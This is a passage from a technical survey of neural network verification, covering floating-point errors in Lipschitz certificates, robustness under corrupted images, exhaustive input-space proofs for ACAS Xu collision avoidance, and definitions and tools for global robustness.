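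Szász and colleagues point out that exact arithmetic in the verifier does not help, because the deployed network still rounds. Murray (2026) confirmed this in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, using a certifier that has a machine-checked correctness proof and calculates with exact fractions. The certifier compares the margin with the product of a Lipschitz constant and the radius. Murray found false certificates on all three image networks tested, even though this constant usually overstates the network's sensitivity and so leaves some slack for rounding errors.

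For normally trained networks, these false certificates had radii of about two millionths or less. At the standard radii, a search found no image that refuted a certificate. Murray then modified the weights to amplify rounding errors. The altered MNIST network kept an accuracy of 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a Euclidean radius of 0.3, but the search refuted 24 of these certificates. For CIFAR-10, it refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9% of those issued. These counts are lower bounds because the search can miss counterexamples.

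Murray addresses this by making the certifier account for rounding. A network run in floating-point arithmetic has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The new certifier keeps the Lipschitz constant L of the real-number network and separately computes a bound E on the rounding error anywhere in the region. It certifies an input only if the input's margin exceeds L·ε + E. A second version tightens E by measuring the network's rounding errors against a higher-precision run before deployment.

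| Data | Euclidean radius | Certified accuracy, rounding ignored | With rounding limit | With limit and measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The loss is small except on CIFAR-10, where the certified radius is tiny compared with the size of the inputs and the average rounding limit slightly exceeds the allowance for the perturbation. The certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted, and it certified nothing on the altered networks at the standard radii.

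This closes the gap for fully connected networks with simple activations under standard 32-bit arithmetic. The method certifies nothing with 16-bit numbers, which large models often use. The theory has a machine-checked proof, but the program that implements it does not. The leading competition tools, including α,β-CROWN, still assume real arithmetic, so strictly speaking, their results apply only to an idealised network. Murray's searches suggest that this assumption matters little for an ordinary network at ordinary radii, but it matters a great deal when the user has reason to distrust whoever supplied the network.

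Another solution is to change the network so that its arithmetic matches the proof. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and intermediate values to a coarse grid, which can remove rounding errors completely. Szász and colleagues expect that a verifier for ordinary floating-point networks will have to assume a fixed order of operations and follow it exactly.

### Corrupted images and new test sets

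Certified accuracy is computed on one test set and can fall when the data change. In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) measured this for randomised smoothing on standard sets of corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. They compared average certified radii, counting the radius as zero for misclassified images.

On CIFAR-10, noise, pixelation and compression reduced the average radius only from 0.461 to 0.435, while fog, frost, snow, and changes in brightness or contrast reduced it to 0.301. On ImageNet, fog and the other corruptions in that group reduced it from 0.600 to 0.155. This is probably because smoothed classifiers train on Gaussian noise, which mostly alters fine detail, while fog alters large areas of an image together. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) reports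 that a standard smoothed classifier's average radius on corrupted CIFAR-10 images also fell with severity, from 0.392 at the mildest of five levels to 0.298 at the harshest.

Every certificate remains valid despite these results. A smoothed classifier can compute a new certificate for each foggy image, and that certificate is as reliable as any other. But certified accuracy on clean images is a poor predictor of performance in bad weather. Training can recover part of the loss. Sun, Mehra and colleagues trained on images with changes to both fine and coarse structure, and penalised inconsistent answers. For fog and similar corruptions, this raised the average radius to 0.384 on CIFAR-10 and 0.239 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is still far below the 0.600 that the original model had on clean images.

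Mao and colleagues measured the ordinary accuracy of networks on MNIST digits with 15 kinds of corruption that were absent from training. Networks trained for max-norm certificates did better than normally trained ones on many corruptions but failed when the brightness changed. The networks with the highest certified accuracy were not consistently the best on corrupted digits, so measuring one kind of accuracy does not replace measuring the other.

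They also found that certified networks tend to fail on the same images. At radius 0.3, six networks trained by different methods all failed to certify the same 452 of the 10,000 test digits. If the failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been close to zero. Certified accuracy therefore depends heavily on how many difficult images a test set contains.

Certified robustness can also depend on chance during training. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed, which fixes the random choices in training. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At a max-norm radius of 0.007, α,β-CROWN certified an average of 54.3% of 100 test images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. By comparison,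 the largest improvement in the 11 papers on certified robustness that Le and Cao surveyed was 9.85 points.

The comparison with those papers is not quite fair, because the ten networks were not trained to be certifiable. The radius also lies where the certification rate drops steeply, from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so small differences between networks have large effects on the rate. The spread may be much smaller for networks trained to be certified.

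A developer might keep the network with the most certificates, since each certificate holds for its network regardless of the other networks. Le and Cao tested whether this advantage carries over to new images by splitting the 100 test images in half. On MNIST, the numbers of certificates in the two halves correlated at 0.966 or higher. For frost detection in photographs of the surface of Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.311. Sampling noise may explain part of this weakness, since a rate measured on 50 images has a standard error of up to seven percentage points. Predicting how often a network will be certifiable on new data therefore requires a larger sample and a statistical bound, which a later section discusses.

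## Exhaustive proof: dividing the whole input space into certified regions

The most direct way to prove that a specification holds for every input is to divide the input space into cells and certify each one. Unlike the regions around test images, the cells leave no gaps, so together the proofs cover every input. The difficulty is that this requires a large number of cells.

On the unit square, the output of the example network, f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), never exceeds 2, but interval arithmetic over the whole square proves only that it is at most 3. Dividing the square into smaller cells gives tighter bounds. In a square cell with side h and lower left corner (a, b), x1 + x2 is at most a + b + 2h and x1 − x2 is at most a − b + h. If the difference can be positive, the bound on the output is the sum of these two limits, 2a + 3h. Otherwise, the second ReLU outputs zero and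 the bound is a + b + 2h, which never exceeds 2. The largest bound over all cells is therefore 2 + h, which occurs along the right edge, where a = 1 − h.

The error therefore equals the side of a cell, h, and the number of cells is 1/h². Proving that the output never exceeds 2.1 takes 100 cells, and proving that it never exceeds 2.01 takes 10,000. In the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, a grid with side 0.1 has 10⁷⁸⁴ cells.

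### Splitting only where a bound fails

Most cells in a uniform grid are smaller than they need to be. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) presented ReluVal, a branch-and-bound verifier that splits the input box instead of the ReLUs. ReluVal halves the range of one input when the bounds are inconclusive and a test point shows no violation. In the example network, quartering only the squares whose interval bounds fail proves 2.1 with 46 cells instead of 100, because the left half of the square needs only two cells.

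ReluVal also computes tighter bounds than plain intervals. It expresses each unit as a formula in the inputs while the ReLUs are stable, and uses numeric bounds where they are not. In the example, these formulas are exact in every cell that does not cross the diagonal x1 = x2, so only cells that cross it may need further splitting, and 13 cells are enough.

Sometimes no splitting is needed. ReluVal bounds the slope of the output with respect to each input, and if the slope cannot change sign within a cell, only the two ends of that input's range need checking. The example network's output never falls when either input rises, so its maximum is at (1, 1), where a single evaluation gives 2.

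Wang and colleagues prove that splitting always converges. Dividing each input's range into N equal parts limits the overestimate to at most a constant divided by N. But this produces N^d cells for d inputs, so halving the limit multiplies the number of cells by 2^d, which is 32 for five inputs and about 10²³⁶ for 784. Adaptive splitting avoids much of this growth when a few inputs matter most or when the output is far from the threshold in most of the domain. It helps much less when the output is close to the threshold along a whole surface, because covering that surface alone can take about N^(d−1) small cells. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs, Wang and colleagues went back to local regions and certified 956 of 1,000 test images at one radius and 721 at twice that radius.

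### Cells that follow the network's own linear pieces

Cells can be boxes, but they can also be the regions in which every ReLU keeps the same on or off state, so that the network is linear. Each such region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and linear programming gives exact bounds on the network's output within it. The example network has two linear regions in the square, one on each side of the diagonal.

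*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) describes how to visit every region. For a network with one hidden layer, the search starts at any input and records which ReLUs are on. It then flips one ReLU at a time and uses a linear program to check whether any input has the new pattern. It adds each new pattern that occurs to a queue and repeats these steps for every pattern in the queue until none are left. For deeper networks, it repeats this search within each region of the previous layer. Xu and colleagues prove that the search finds every region.

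Their two-input network with 20 ReLUs had 91 regions, although 20 ReLUs have 2²⁰ (about a million) on–off patterns. Few patterns occur because 20 straight lines can cut a plane into at most 211 pieces. This advantage disappears in high dimensions, because a layer with at least as many inputs as ReLUs can produce every pattern. The worst case is then exponential again, as expected for an NP-complete problem.

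### ACAS Xu: five inputs and 45 networks

The prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, became the standard test for such proofs because they have few inputs and a safety-critical purpose. Katz and colleagues explain that the original design used a lookup table of more than 2 GB, too large to fit comfortably on certified aircraft hardware. The 45 networks that could replace it need less than 3 MB.

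Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its relative heading, and the two speeds. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network is used. The network scores five kinds of advice, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The five options are "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and a weak or strong turn to either side.

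Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, and Wang and colleagues checked the same ten with ReluVal. The table lists five of them. The shares of the input space follow from the ranges in each property's definition, and the times are totals over all the networks concerned.

| Property | Networks | Share of input space | Katz and colleagues | Time for ReluVal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
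| Intruder distant and much slower: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a limit | 45 | 0.02% | Proved for 41 in 110 hours, no answer for 4 | 4.1 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0.0000025% | Proved in 7.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0.05% | Proved in 50 hours | 47 seconds |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | 0.1% | Refuted in 11 hours | 40 seconds |
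| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | 100% | No answer | 2.6 hours |

None of the proofs by Katz and colleagues covers more than about 0.05% of a network's input space. The property for a faraway intruder applies to only one network and to relative headings within a range of 0.3 degrees. Only the last property in the table covers a whole input space. Wang and colleagues give a time for checking it but don't say whether it holds. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) later reported an input that violates the property, and the verifier nnenum also found it false.

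A network can violate a property without being faulty. Under another of the ten properties, "clear of conflict" must never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks but judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. According to Wang and colleagues, two of those 35 networks don't violate the property, and the counterexamples reported for them came from rounding errors in Reluplex. ReluVal rounds its bounds outward to avoid such errors.

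Even a small network can divide its input space very finely. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) analysed the same property with an exact method that tracks each piece separately. For one network, the analysis took about 20 hours and produced 1,003,886 pieces from 0.02% of the input space. If the rest is divided as finely, the whole space contains about five billion pieces.

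Verifiers have become much faster since then. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of a network and one of the ten properties. Some of these combinations had originally taken days.

### Why network properties do not make the aircraft safe

Even if all ten properties held, the aircraft could still collide, because each property concerns one output of one network and an encounter is a sequence of outputs. The system gives new advice every second, each turn changes the next inputs, and the advice affects which network runs next. Advice that is reasonable at every step can still lead to a collision if the aircraft turns too slowly or the advice keeps changing. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) therefore calls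 the properties "only sanity checks".

Closed-loop verification includes the motion of the aircraft in the proof. Julian and Kochenderfer built two open-source systems modelled on early versions of the ACAS X family, one for climbing and descending and one for turning. Their method uses a verifier to bound the network's outputs and find which advice it could give, then computes every position the aircraft could reach by following that advice. If no sequence of steps leads to a near mid-air collision, the system is safe.

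They proved both systems safe under stated limits on how the aircraft can accelerate and turn. When they relaxed these limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters. Some of these may not be real, because the method overestimates where the aircraft can go. The proof for the turning system also fixed both speeds, which left its networks with three inputs.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) attempted a proof for the original 45 networks over the full range of speeds. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favour the system. They also rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. Every state in a grid cell then produces the same network input, so running the network once certifies the whole cell. This works for networks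 of any size or type, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

The search runs backwards from the collision. Bak and Tran divided all states in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart into 1,267,200 sets. For each set, the program computes where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and keeps the states in which the network would have given the required advice. It repeats this step until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, a distance at which the system is not yet active. If the aircraft reach that distance, the program has found a complete path to a collision.

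The search usually found such a path within a minute. The original networks also led to a collision from the same starting point without rounding. In one case, the aircraft was moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from a weak left to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the input a likely cause.

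The program found no path to a collision when the aircraft's own speed was restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. It checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. This proof applies only to the system with rounded inputs, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy that version. The proof also checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft approaching each other at more than 2,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks, so a complete proof would have to cover the time in between.

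Simulation would probably have missed many of these failures. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters, the number used in an earlier evaluation of the networks. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When their vertical separation changed, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. In the same-altitude simulations, every colliding intruder flew faster than 927 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390.

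One can also choose a network property that does imply safety. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts from a control envelope, which is a set of permitted actions for each state, and a proof that any controller that stays within it is safe forever. For a car following another car, the envelope always permits full braking but permits other accelerations only when distance and speed meet certain conditions. From this proof, the paper derives the specification that the network must choose a permitted action in every state the envelope covers. The safety proof then applies to any network that meets this specification, for trips of any length.

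These specifications usually contain products of variables, which ordinary verifiers cannot handle. Teuber and colleagues therefore break them into linear parts and resolve the remaining cases exactly. For a vertical collision-avoidance system, they proved safety in some scenarios and listed every unsafe region in others. The guarantee still depends on the model of the physical system, and someone must first find the envelope and prove it safe.

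### Measuring the verified share

A partition is useful even when the specification is false or the verifier runs out of time, because the certified cells still count. Suppose the specification for the example network is that the output is at most 1.5. With 100 equal cells, interval bounds prove it in 67 and show that it fails throughout another 13. The specification therefore holds on between 67% and 87% of the square. (The exact share is about 71.9%.)

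Wang and colleagues used ReluVal in this way on an ACAS Xu network. They fixed four of the five inputs and varied the distance to the intruder from 400 to 10,000 feet. Of 262,144 intervals, they proved 163,915 safe, and all the violations were at distances above 6,402 feet. A developer could use these results to switch to a different controller in the unsafe range.

An ordinary verifier stops at the first counterexample, which reveals little about how common violations are. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) instead counts the inputs that violate a property. For one ACAS Xu network and the property that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score, it counted at least 23,547 violating points on a grid with three decimal places. Exact counting is harder than finding one violation. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) notes that computing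 the full set of such inputs is #P-hard, the counting counterpart of NP-hard.

This set is a preimage, which contains all the inputs that the network maps to a given set of outputs. Practical methods approximate it with simpler regions. Some methods guarantee that every input in these regions belongs to the preimage, but they cannot guarantee in advance how much of the preimage the regions cover. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* points out that these methods have to estimate the coverage by sampling as they run, and proposes a method with a probabilistic guarantee instead.

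*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) extends an earlier tool from moderately sized, fully connected networks to convolutional image classifiers. The paper uses the tool on patch attacks, in which a sticker or a patch of light covers part of an image. The result is the share of possible patches under which the network still meets its specification, and it still holds for only one image at a time.

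Another approach puts upper and lower bounds on the probability of a violation when inputs follow a given distribution. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) formulates this problem for ACAS Xu with inputs distributed uniformly over the property's region. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) obtained tighter bounds than the tool ProbStar for the "clear of conflict" property. A branch-and-bound tool in the same comparison timed out on all of these ACAS Xu tests, even though the networks have only five inputs and the property covers 0.02% of the input space.

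A share by volume does not give the failure rate in use, because real encounters are not spread evenly over the input space. An attacker can also choose inputs from the unverified part. The shares and maps are more useful to developers, who can retrain a network on its unsafe regions. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) does this for networks that separate a controlled system's safe states from its unsafe ones. The training procedure collects whole violating regions, with 95% coverage in a small example, instead of correcting one counterexample at a time, so it needs fewer rounds of verification and retraining.

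## Proofs over all pairs of inputs: global robustness

Dividing the input space into cells proves facts about single outputs, such as that a score stays below a limit everywhere. Global robustness concerns pairs of inputs because it requires any two nearby inputs to get the same class. Only a constant classifier satisfies this everywhere, so the definitions in use either exempt some inputs or limit how much the scores can change instead of the class.

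The examples below again use the network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) on the unit square. The threshold is now 1, so outputs below 1 mean "low" and all others mean "high". An input may change by at most ε = 0.1 in max-norm.

### Four definitions

The simplest definition limits how far the output can move. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, require of one chosen output that

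for all x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ β.

This definition applies to every input. The example network satisfies it with β = 0.2, because raising both inputs by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2, the most that any permitted change can shift it. The definition suits controllers, such as an adaptive cruise control whose commands should not jump when the traffic barely changes. For classifiers, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object that it does not determine whether the class changes. In the example, an output shift of 0.2 changes the class at f = 0.9 but not at f = 0.5.

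Leino and colleagues let the model abstain. They add an extra answer, ⊥, for "no answer" and require of the model's answers F that

for all x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ F(x) = F(x′) or F(x) = ⊥ or F(x′) = ⊥.

A strip of inputs on which the model abstains then separates the classes. In the example, the model only needs to abstain when its output is within 0.1 of the threshold. It then answers "low" only below 0.9 and "high" only above 1.1, and two inputs within 0.1 of each other cannot have outputs more than 0.2 apart. A model that always abstains also satisfies the definition, so the guarantee means little unless we also know what share of inputs the model answers.

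A third definition exempts inputs on which the model has low confidence. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen define confidence as the margin, the score of the predicted class minus the highest other score. They require, for each class separately, that

for all x and every permitted change x′ of x: conf(x) ≥ δ ⇒ class(x′) = class(x).

They look for the smallest δ that makes this true. In the example, if confidence is the distance from the threshold, δ must be just above 0.2, because a change of 0.1 can move an output of 0.8 to the threshold. Every input with a confidence of at least δ has a local certificate. Once this is proved, a user can tell from a new input's confidence that it is certified, without running a verifier.

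This definition is asymmetric, because only x has to be confident. Athavale and colleagues consider it too strict for some uses and propose a symmetric version:

for all x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, conf(x) > τ and conf(x′) > τ ⇒ class(x) = class(x′).

Their confidence is a probability computed with softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Suppose the network classifies a photo as a dog with 95% confidence but, after a small change to the photo, classifies it as a cat with 60% confidence. With τ at 80%, this violates the asymmetric definition but not the symmetric one. The symmetric definition is enough if the system rejects every answer below 80%, because it would then reject the cat answer. A system that acts on every answer needs the asymmetric definition.

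The symmetric definition and the one with abstention are equivalent for a model that abstains exactly when its confidence is τ or less.

| Definition | Exempted | Requirement in the example | Share of the square exempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded output change | Nothing | β of at least 0.2 | 0% |
| Abstention | Inputs without an answer | No answer within 0.1 of the threshold | 14.5% |
| Asymmetric confidence | Inputs with low confidence | Confidence above 0.2 | 28% |
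| Symmetric confidence | Pairs in which either input has low confidence | Confidence above 0.1 | 14.5% |

### Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant K for f guarantees that |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K·‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′. If f(x) lies a distance m from the threshold, no change to x smaller than m/K can move the output across it, so m/K is a certified radius at x.

With several classes, each score has its own constant. For the predicted class j and each rival class i, Leino and colleagues compare the score of j with the score of i plus (Ki + Kj)·ε. This assumes the worst case, in which j's score falls and i's rises as fast as their constants allow. If any rival could then match j's score, the model abstains. They prove that a model that abstains this way at radius ε/2 satisfies their global definition of robustness at ε.

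In the example, the true constant for the max-norm is 2. The output is 2·x1 on one side of the diagonal and x1 + x2 on the other, and the slopes add up to 2 in both cases. At ε = 0.1, every input whose output is more than 0.2 from the threshold therefore has a certificate. Almost all the exempted inputs need the exemption, because every input with an output of at least 0.8 and less than 1.2 has an input of the other class within 0.1.

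Computing the true constant of a large network is intractable in general, so most methods compute an upper bound for each layer and multiply the bounds. In the example, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 can each change by up to 2 per unit of change in the input, a ReLU never enlarges a change, and the final addition can double it. The product is 4, which exempts all inputs within 0.4 of the threshold, or 52% of the square instead of 28%. The product is too high because no single change in the input can change both the sum and the difference by the maximum amount. The sum changes most when x1 and x2 move in the same direction, and the difference changes most when they move in opposite directions.

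With the Euclidean norm, the product is exact here. The first layer reflects the plane and stretches all distances by √2, and the output layer contributes another factor of √2, so the product is 2, which is also the true constant. A layer with an orthogonal weight matrix, which preserves all lengths, makes the product tight. This explains why the large Lipschitz-trained networks certify Euclidean changes. Leino and colleagues found that the corresponding product for the max-norm was loose.

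Ordinary training produces networks whose constants are too large to be useful. For a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, Leino and colleagues computed an upper limit on the constant of more than ten million, so even a margin of 10 would certify a radius of less than a millionth. They therefore trained networks with an additional class, ⊥, that is never the right answer, so that training penalises the network for every image it cannot certify. The limit fell to 15.8, which was at most about 44% too high, since the true constant was at least 11.0.

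One objection to a global constant is that the steepest spot anywhere in the input space determines the radius everywhere, even where the function is nearly flat. In response, Leino and colleagues prove that if local constants certify a finite set of points, there is another classifier that gives those points the same answers and certifies all of them with a single global constant. The proof constructs a function whose output grows steadily with distance from the class boundary, but it does not show that training will find such a function.

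Certification is also very fast with a global constant, which has to be computed only once. Leino and colleagues certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds, while randomised smoothing took 36,845 seconds (more than ten hours). Their certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 was 58.4%, and Hu and colleagues reached 81.7% in 2026.

Much of this progress came from ways to keep the weights orthogonal with less computation. According to Hu and colleagues, most earlier systems had at most 32 million parameters, and their accuracy soon stopped improving with size. Hu and colleagues' networks have one to two billion parameters. An ordinary training step would destroy orthogonality, so each of their steps multiplies the weight matrix by a rotation. Because the steps are small, a few matrix multiplications can approximate the rotation. They correct the accumulated error once per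 pass through the training data.

The networks must also combine information from neighbouring parts of an image. Hu and colleagues prove that, if the image wraps around at its edges, a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, possibly with a change of sign. They therefore shift some features by one position horizontally or vertically and use the orthogonal layers to mix them. On ImageNet at radius 1, certified accuracy was up to 8% higher than with earlier Lipschitz networks.

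Other researchers compute tighter constants with semidefinite programs, which are optimisation problems whose unknowns are matrices. ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) point out that such a program scales poorly when it covers a whole network. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, they replace it with smaller constraints for each layer, projected onto random low-dimensional subspaces.

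Lipschitz-trained networks are by far the largest with a guarantee over all pairs of inputs. The guarantee comes from their design, so no search is needed afterwards. This design reduces the number of useful answers, as the low certified accuracies on ImageNet in the first section show. The approach also does not carry over directly to transformers because, as Hu and colleagues note, attention has no straightforward Lipschitz limit.

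### Searching for the most confident counterexample

For a network already trained in the ordinary way, a verifier has to search over pairs of inputs. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen built VHAGaR, which computes the smallest confidence δ above which no permitted change to an input alters the network's classification. Besides max-norm changes, it handles brightness, contrast, shifts, rotations by a fixed angle, black squares and arbitrary patches.

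VHAGaR reverses the problem and looks for the most confident input that some permitted change can still push into another class. In the example, one answer is (0.4, 0.2), with output 0.8 and confidence 0.2. Moving it to (0.5, 0.3) raises the output to 1.

The search has three parts:

- The program writes the network down twice, once for the input and once for its changed version, as a mixed-integer program. This is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Each ReLU gets one such variable per copy to record whether it is on.
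- It then looks for links between the copies. If the change blackens one pixel, a first-layer unit that does not depend on this pixel has the same value in both copies, so one on–off variable is enough. A unit with a positive weight on the pixel can only fall. Such links carry over to later layers and rule out many combinations.
- An attack starts from up to 10,000 inputs of varying confidence and adjusts both the inputs and the changes to them, looking for confident inputs that can still be misclassified. Each success proves that δ must be higher than that input's confidence.

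Meanwhile, the solver lowers an upper limit on δ until the two limits meet or time runs out. If time runs out first, the result is a range certain to contain the true value. The links and the attack together made the search 78.6 times faster.

With three hours for each pair of classes, the average gap between the two limits was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, an earlier verifier. These gaps are in the networks' own score units, and the largest margin any input can reach ranged from 3.3 to 147 across networks. Marabou's upper limits in the main results were all above this largest margin, so they gave no guarantee for any actual input. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Marabou because it normally checks one given δ and here had to find the smallest one by repeated halving.

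The table gives some of VHAGaR's results, averaged over pairs of classes. Confidence is a percentage of the largest margin that any input can reach. Where the limits did not meet, the table gives the range between them.

| Network | Permitted change | Smallest confidence that guarantees robustness | Highest confidence of any image in the data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 neurons, trained against attacks | Each pixel by up to 0.05 | 57–58% | 73% |
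| MNIST, 100 neurons, trained against attacks | Each pixel by up to 0.1 | 80–81% | 73% |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | Each pixel by up to 0.05 | 23–44% | 30% |
| MNIST, 2,077 neurons | Each pixel by up to 0.05 | 25% | 42% |
| MNIST, 2,077 neurons | Black square of 5 × 5 pixels near the centre | 18–19% | 42% |
| MNIST, 2,077 neurons | Shift by 1 to 3 pixels in both directions | 99% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10, 664 neurons | Any change to a patch of up to 5 × 5 pixels near the centre | 29–34% | 43% |

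Together, the last two columns show whether each proof covers any real images. For shifts, the proof covers inputs with at least 99% of the largest possible confidence, but the most confident MNIST image reaches only 42%, so on these averages the theorem, though true, applies to no digit in the data set. The same goes for the smallest network at 0.1. For the 550-neuron network, the proof starts at 44% and the most confident image reaches 30%, so on these averages it covers no image either. However, the search for this network ran out of time, and the true minimum could be as low as 23%. In the other four rows, the proof can cover the most confident real images, but the exact share of images covered is unknown.

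The high figure for shifts comes from inputs unlike those in the data set. Among 70,000 inputs from the data set, those that a shift could cause to be misclassified had a confidence of at most 25%. Such samples describe images like those in the data set better than the proof does, but they don't guarantee anything about new ones.

A developer can still use the results to find where a network is weak. In the 550-neuron network, a black square near the centre cannot change an image's classification from 5 to 4 if the image's margin is above 2. Ruling out a change from 5 to 0 requires a margin above 13.

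### Zonotopes that carry two runs together

VHAGaR searches both copies exactly, which can take hours. TwoSafe, a tool by Athavale and colleagues, instead uses zonotopes to compute bounds on both runs and on the difference between them. A zonotope describes a set as a centre plus fixed directions, each multiplied by its own coefficient between −1 and 1.

For the unit square, x1 = 0.5 + 0.5·p1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5·p2, where p1 and p2 are the coefficients. The first layer then computes

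x1 + x2 = 1 + 0.5·p1 + 0.5·p2 and x1 − x2 = 0.5·p1 − 0.5·p2.

Both formulas use the same coefficients, which preserves the link between them. The first ReLU is always on and changes nothing. The second is unstable. For an input z between −1 and 1, its output lies between z/2 and z/2 + 0.5, so it can be written as z/2 + 0.25 + 0.25·q, where q is a new coefficient. The network's output is then 1.25 + 0.75·p1 + 0.25·p2 + 0.25·q, which is at most 2.5, the same as the linear bound in the first section.

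Computing a separate zonotope for each of two nearby inputs and subtracting gives a loose bound on the difference between their outputs. Each zonotope has its own error coefficient for the second ReLU, and the two errors do not cancel. At ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.7, although the true maximum is 0.2.

A differential zonotope keeps a separate account of the difference from the start. The two inputs must be free to differ by up to ε, but no more, and both must stay within the square. Athavale and colleagues achieve this with one shared coefficient p and two small private ones, s and s′. For each entry of the input,

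x = 0.5 + 0.45·p + 0.05·s and x′ = 0.5 + 0.45·p + 0.05·s′.

The difference is 0.05·s − 0.05·s′, which is at most 0.1 in absolute value. A proof in the proof assistant Isabelle shows that this encoding covers exactly the permitted pairs.

Let d1 and d2 be the differences in the two inputs. The sums x1 + x2 in the two runs differ by d1 + d2, and so do the outputs of the first ReLU. The inputs to the second ReLU differ by d1 − d2, which is between −0.2 and 0.2. Its outputs differ by an amount between zero and d1 − d2. The straight-line bound that Fukuda and colleagues describe for this step puts this difference within 0.1 of (d1 − d2)/2. The outputs of the network therefore differ by at most 1.5·0.1 + 0.5·0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3.

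After the last layer, TwoSafe uses a linear program to check, for every pair of different classes, whether the network could confidently predict one class in the first run and the other in the second. If no pair is possible, the proof is complete. Otherwise, TwoSafe tests the suspected counterexample on the real network. If it is a false alarm, TwoSafe splits the range of one coefficient and repeats the analysis for both halves. It cannot split the input space instead, because separate proofs for each half would miss pairs of inputs on opposite sides of the cut, such as x1 = 0.48 and x1 = 0.52.

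Athavale and colleagues allowed two hours per test. The table lists the lowest confidence threshold τ at which each proof succeeded.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | ε | Asymmetric definition | Symmetric definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle classification at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7, after 6,742 seconds | 0.6, after 6,914 seconds |
| Activity recognition from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
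| Activity recognition from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

On these three networks, the group's 2024 tool, which had handled at most 15 ReLUs, ran out of time or memory or reported false counterexamples. The largest network was among the easiest to verify. TwoSafe completed all its proofs for that network within seconds and without splitting, probably helped by training that favours small weights. For ε = 0.01, which is 1/200 of each sensor's range, TwoSafe also found a genuine counterexample to the symmetric definition at τ = 0.6.

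Five hundred ReLUs is a record only for global robustness definitions based on softmax confidence. VHAGaR had already handled a network with 2,077 neurons and 784 inputs under its margin-based definition. Athavale and colleagues do not compare the two tools.

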